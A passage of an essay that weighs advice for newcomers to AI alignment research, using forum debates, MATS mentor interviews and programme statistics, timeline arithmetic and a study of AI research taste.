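The highest-scoring comment on the EA Forum copy, with 18 points, came from Alex HT, who quoted the post's claim about reaching the frontier in six months to a year and asked how people should do this.

The claim is believable if "near the frontier" means knowing what everyone is working on. A newcomer who spent a week on each of the 24 entries in Larsen and Lifland's survey would finish in under six months. But a week isn't enough to learn to extend the more mathematical agendas, and for infra-Bayesianism it might not be enough to follow the introduction. Learning to prove new theorems could easily take more than a year, depending on what the person already knows. Trap 7 is therefore better advice for someone choosing an agenda than for someone who has already chosen a difficult one.

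Whether years of study are worth it also depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, and some commenters in the EA Forum thread on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* disagreed sharply about that. One had a "strongly held inside view" that a critical tipping point was less than ten years away. When someone called this view fringe, they objected and asked for evidence that there was more time. They apologized for sounding hostile and explained that the prospect frightened them. In another comment, someone argued that if artificial general intelligence was two or three years off, two years of preparation would take up much of the remaining time, and that even with five to ten years, it might be better to start working on the problem directly.

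Suppose someone has *T* years in which their work can matter. They can start now, or study for *p* years first and then work *r* times as productively. Studying first gives the equivalent of *r*(*T* − *p*) years of work instead of *T*, so it gets more done only if *r* is greater than *T*/(*T* − *p*).

| Years left | Needed gain in productivity after 2 years of study | After 4 years of study |
|---|---|---|
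| 3 | 3 times | no time left to work |
| 5 | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 1.25 times | 1.7 times |
| 30 | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |

With three years left, the comment is clearly right. With ten, two years of study make up for the lost time if they make a person 25% more productive, which a good course of study could easily do for someone who lacks the basics. The required gain is actually somewhat larger, because people who start at once also learn as they work, and early results may be worth more because others can build on them. Still, the case for skipping the study is no longer obvious at ten years, and at thirty Raveh's case for a long education looks quite strong.

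A newcomer therefore can't properly apply trap 7 without some view on timelines, and most newcomers will have borrowed theirs. A student who abandons a degree because a respected researcher expects AGI in three years, for example, avoids trap 7 but falls into trap 4. The commenter with the short timelines hoped that any student clever enough to help with alignment could think the question through and form a correct inside view. That is optimistic, since the people arguing in the thread had presumably thought about it and still disagreed.

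## What later evidence says about how newcomers should start

Wasil and Larsen disagree with their critics about three questions: whether forming ideas before reading helps, whether a newcomer should build an inside view or join a mentor's project, and how long to prepare. Mentors and training programmes have since reported a good deal about all three. Most of this evidence is informed opinion or figures about people a programme had already selected. None of it comes from an experiment that told some newcomers to follow the advice and others to ignore it.

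### Whether ideas formed before reading help

*Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) came out 18 days before the list of traps. In it, John Wentworth responded to people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research, as venture capitalists back many companies hoping that a few succeed. That strategy works only if the bets don't all fail for the same reason, and Wentworth thought newcomers' bets did. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another system or finding flaws in its plans. People who knew fewer of the standard arguments tended to propose training on human feedback, the starting point of the game tree above. People with a background in theory often reinvented inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want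 from what they do. Wentworth himself had started with a version of that.

If he is right, one argument for trap 1 is weaker. Naive hypotheses are worth collecting if newcomers look at different things. But if 75 out of 100 newcomers bring variants of the same idea and the other 25 each bring a different one, the field gets only 26 ideas.

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on inner and outer alignment, commented that the common ideas were reasonable directions, but were whole research topics and not yet solutions. Later events partly support him. Anthropic now studies how far AI agents can do alignment research, using problems, such as deception, where existing benchmarks can measure success. This doesn't show that the approach will work, but it does show that an idea can be the first thing most newcomers think of and still be worth years of research.

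Wentworth wanted newcomers to attack their own plans, either with the game tree or in a group that pokes holes in everybody's proposals. He didn't conclude that they should read more before having ideas. His impression was that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and that the MATS programme he had just taught cut about three years from this for the median participant. He fairly called this impression "very tentative and subjective", since he had taught about a dozen people for one summer and judged their project ideas himself, with no comparison group. If the estimate is even roughly right, early ideas are useful mainly as practice, because people learn from finding out why their plan fails even if hundreds of others have already found out the same thing.

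Radford Neal, another commenter, thought it was risky to get that practice from a mentor. A newcomer who hears that idea B fails because of Y will probably drop B, when the field may need someone to notice that Y is wrong. Neal thought people find it easier to question a dismissal they read in a paper than one they hear from a mentor. On this view, reading protects a newcomer's independence better than talking does, which is nearly the opposite of what Wasil and Larsen suggest. Wentworth replied that he gave his mentees very little feedback on their ideas so they wouldn't get used to deferring to him, and that the exercises work best among peers.

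Refine, run in 2022 by the London AI safety company Conjecture, came closest to directly testing whether a programme can produce independent thinkers. It aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) describes what the five participants were doing a few weeks after it ended, and the organizer scored the result as zero out of five. Two were pursuing their own research, though not along radically different lines, and a third was still working out an agenda. The fourth had found an opportunity in building up the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

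Recruitment was part of the explanation. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so the applicants were similar in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. The organizer also thought the teaching should have started with exercises, an early effort to find holes in participants' models of alignment, and a broad overview of existing work. This last suggestion is some evidence against the warning in trap 1, because the organizer wanted original thinkers and decided that they needed the overview first.

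That none of the five participants produced a radically new agenda is still weak evidence that such programmes can't work. Even if each had a 20% chance of doing so, which would be remarkably high, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers thought the group had come to understand the problem deeply. Refine seems to have produced good but fairly ordinary researchers, and it gives little reason to think that encouraging independence is enough to produce unusual ones.

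### Whether to build an inside view or join a mentor's agenda

In February 2023 Wasil published *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, based on interviews with seven current or former MATS mentors about what made their most promising scholars stand out and what most scholars lacked. The mentors talked a lot about persistence and social skills. They said many scholars lost heart when one or two directions failed, or wasted time trying to solve everything alone. The best ones stayed curious when they had no clear direction, emailed people for help, got to know other scholars, and could briefly say in meetings what they had done and where they were stuck. Mentors who worked on language models also valued experience with those models.

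This supports the remedy for trap 3. Wasil noticed that junior people usually worried about not being clever enough or not having a PhD, which the mentors hardly mentioned. Commenters suspected that the mentors were being polite, since few people like to say their better students were smarter. Wasil replied that he had listened for polite substitutes, such as "better judgment", but had rarely heard any. One commenter pointed out that several of the skills the mentors valued correlate with intelligence. Another, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, would nearly always choose someone excellent at two or three of these skills over someone with world-class olympiad results who was middling at them. Politeness probably helps explain why the mentors rarely mentioned intelligence, but it doesn't explain why they said so much about asking for help.

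The mentors valued inside views, meaning strong, concrete models of AI safety, but disagreed about how to form them. Some thought people develop them by talking to those who already have them and by trying to solve problems, while others stressed thinking at length on one's own. One said working closely with a mentor was best. Mentors also thought scholars undervalued reading, and one had read everything on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog.

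The interviews are biased because all seven mentors were describing people who had joined a mentorship programme, so their answers were unlikely to include anyone who does best alone. MATS was also paying Wasil as a contractor, though he wrote that the views were his own.

Larsen's own experience makes the choice look less stark, because it suggests that a good mentor can help a newcomer form an inside view. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he estimates that the programme helped him learn more than three times as fast. Without it, he says, he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism alone because he liked mathematics and had no inside view on which parts of alignment mattered. So the post's example for trap 6 was probably partly autobiographical, and a programme with a mentor got Larsen out of the trap. A testimonial on a recruiting page is bound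 to be favourable, but this one fits what the mentors told Wasil.

L Rudolf L's 2024 essay on research skill describes two opposite mistakes. Deferential newcomers think only years in an old institution can make someone a researcher, while hubristic ones think being clever and able to code is enough. L Rudolf L has some sympathy for the second view, because people often learn well by trying things and failing. But research is harder to learn that way than programming, because the feedback is slower and less clear.

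The essay uses simple arithmetic to show why taste matters. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time completes it in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. Someone who picks the right move 60% of the time completes it in 0.6⁴, or 13%. A modest difference in judgement at each step therefore makes the first person about three times as likely to complete the proof.

By the same arithmetic, a newcomer who is right 60% of the time can catch up in two ways. If a mentor reliably chooses the first step, such as the research question, the newcomer needs only three correct moves and succeeds 22% of the time. If the newcomer instead makes three independent attempts at all four steps, at least one works 34% of the time. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a lot of missing taste, but only when each attempt is quick and it is clear whether it worked, and choosing a research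 agenda meets neither condition.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored many MATS scholars, gives similar reasons in his more recent guidance. He defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to follow up. He compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the idea behind it was good. Mentors speed this up by giving newcomers answers they would otherwise have to wait for.

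Nanda suggests a way to learn from a mentor without simply obeying. Before asking which of two experiments to run, the newcomer predicts the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the newcomer asks why, then restates the mentor's reasoning in their own words until both agree that the newcomer understands it. This protects well against trap 4 because the newcomer has to take a position before hearing the expert's. Nanda's advice on intuitions is also better than the advice in trap 5. He advises people to act on their intuitions, write down what they expect to happen, and check later, since people usually become confident well before they become accurate.

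On trap 6, he takes nearly the opposite view from Wasil and Larsen. He thinks it is normal for newcomers to rely on mentors or established research directions, and that trying to force good strategic judgement early on can be counterproductive. He thinks they should first practise the skills with fast feedback, such as coding and running experiments.

That order has a drawback, which shows up in MATS's figures for summer 2023. Scholars had to write a research plan that named a threat, explained how their work would reduce it (the theory of change) and set out a project. The average grade was 74 out of 100, and scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat and the theory of change and do better on the project plan. Some neglected the exercise because they had no use for the grade, but that doesn't obviously explain why they did worse on the first two parts. Even selected and mentored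 newcomers were better at planning research than at explaining its purpose, as one would expect from trap 2.

How much a newcomer needs an inside view depends on the job. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd distinguishes three kinds of researcher. Connectors define new research agendas, Iterators develop agendas through experiments and analysis, and Amplifiers help research teams grow. A Connector needs an inside view, but an Iterator can probably do useful work for a year or two while still forming one.

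An unusual inside view may also make it harder to find a mentor. MATS's application for summer 2026 asked people to rank AI risks and scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data from May 2026, mentors put 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants on their lists, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. This may be because people who reason well arrive at the reference order by themselves. But applicants who disagree with it for good reasons would get the same low score as those who haven't thought about it.

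### How much preparation newcomers need

Wasil and Larsen estimated that newcomers could reach the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, while Wentworth thought people usually needed about five years to do useful work. Both could be right, since a person can know what everyone is working on long before having a good idea of their own. Newcomers still have to decide whether to spend those years on a degree, as Raveh's remark about researchers with PhDs suggests, or on research.

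MATS has admitted many people without doctorates. Of the 60 scholars in summer 2023, 37% had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% had or were pursuing a master's, and 23% a PhD. By January 2026, MATS had supported 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. Later in 2026, MATS reported totals of 631 researchers and more than 220 papers, with 75% of alumni working in the field.

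These figures show that a doctorate isn't necessary for a career in alignment, but not that skipping one is a good idea, because MATS is selective. In summer 2023 it accepted 69 of 461 applicants. For summer 2026, there were about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or roughly one offer for every 18 applicants, according to the May 2026 analysis. Someone admitted without a PhD has usually shown their ability in another way and might have done well on any route.

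A somewhat better test is to compare fellows with each other after admission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* does this by measuring how well applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave. In one cohort of 57 fellows, education, a coding test and self-rated background knowledge together accounted for only 8% of the variation in ratings. In the next two cohorts, of 67 and 55 fellows, the model also included reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record, and it accounted for 34% and 26%. Across three cohorts, the coding test predicted admission fairly well but had practically no relationship to mentors' later ratings.

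This evidence is limited because the groups are small and the programme had already turned away people with neither a degree nor anything to make up for it, which hides some of the effect of education. The analysis also has no named author, and some of its written conclusions contradict its tables. For example, the text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants at bachelor's level, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. In the same table, the share at doctoral level rises from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, then drops to 8% in the fifth. The fifth cohort's shares add up to only 75%, so the 8% may be an error.

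Commenters on Wasil's interviews suggested that a PhD might still teach the habits that mentors value, since doctoral students have to learn what to do when stuck and how to run a meeting with a supervisor. But students often get little help when they are stuck. A former PhD student replied that they had learned most of these things only in the months after leaving, though partly from what had happened during the degree. Others added that PhDs are notoriously hard on mental health.

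Newer advice largely repeats what the post says about trap 7. *AGI safety career advice* says that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start deep learning research and that coding is a much more important prerequisite. In guidance he updated in September 2025, Nanda tells people entering interpretability to learn the bare minimum quickly and then learn by doing research. He adds that interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, with plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and fast feedback. The advice may not apply to a field such as infra-Bayesianism, which shares only the modest computing needs.

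Credentials get more attention than they did in 2022. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a 2026 fellow who had no PhD and no formal research experience, recommends working as hard as possible during the programme because a mentor's endorsement is so valuable to someone with a weak CV. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The fellow's recommendation is sensible career advice, but it makes traps 4 and 6 more tempting, because it is harder to tell a mentor that their agenda makes no sense when the next job depends on their reference.

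### What AI progress changes

Long degrees are riskier if AI will soon do most work. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide from early 2025, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the year in which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. They add up to 62% by the end of 2029, when a student who began a four-year PhD in autumn 2025 would be finishing. It didn't happen in 2025, so removing that year's 19% and rescaling the rest gives 53%. If these numbers are right, there is about an even chance that AI will have taken over most alignment research before the student graduates. But PhD students can do useful research long before graduating, so this is mainly an argument against years of coursework.

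The guide concluded that student groups should favour graduate students and skilled researchers, who could have an impact within two or three years. A commenter accepted that timeframe but thought undergraduates often looked more promising over such a short period, because people with little experience in AI safety had produced some of the best work. They disagreed about how much prior training helps, which also divides Wasil and Larsen from Raveh.

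AI also changes which skills are worth learning. Automation has concentrated on work with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering, which includes much of what newcomers used to learn first. AI can now often do the coding that *AGI safety career advice* put ahead of mathematics. Newcomers still need to understand code well enough to notice when an experiment doesn't test what it should, but months of practice at writing code help them less than they did in 2022. This makes trap 2's warning about learning machine learning for its own sake more relevant.

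Judging which research is worth doing has been harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them. On the final set of 92 pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others did about as well as guessing. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller. The test also measures only agreement with researchers, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

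The researchers' disagreements may matter more to a newcomer than the models' scores. Before Baig and colleagues filtered the data, researchers agreed about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% only for judgements where someone felt strongly confident after the discussion, and that figure is based on 65 comparisons.

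For trap 5, this suggests that talking through a disagreement is worthwhile but often won't resolve it. For trap 4, it is a good reason to show a project idea to several experienced people. If one dislikes it, another may well favor it, so a newcomer who asks only one person could drop a good idea.
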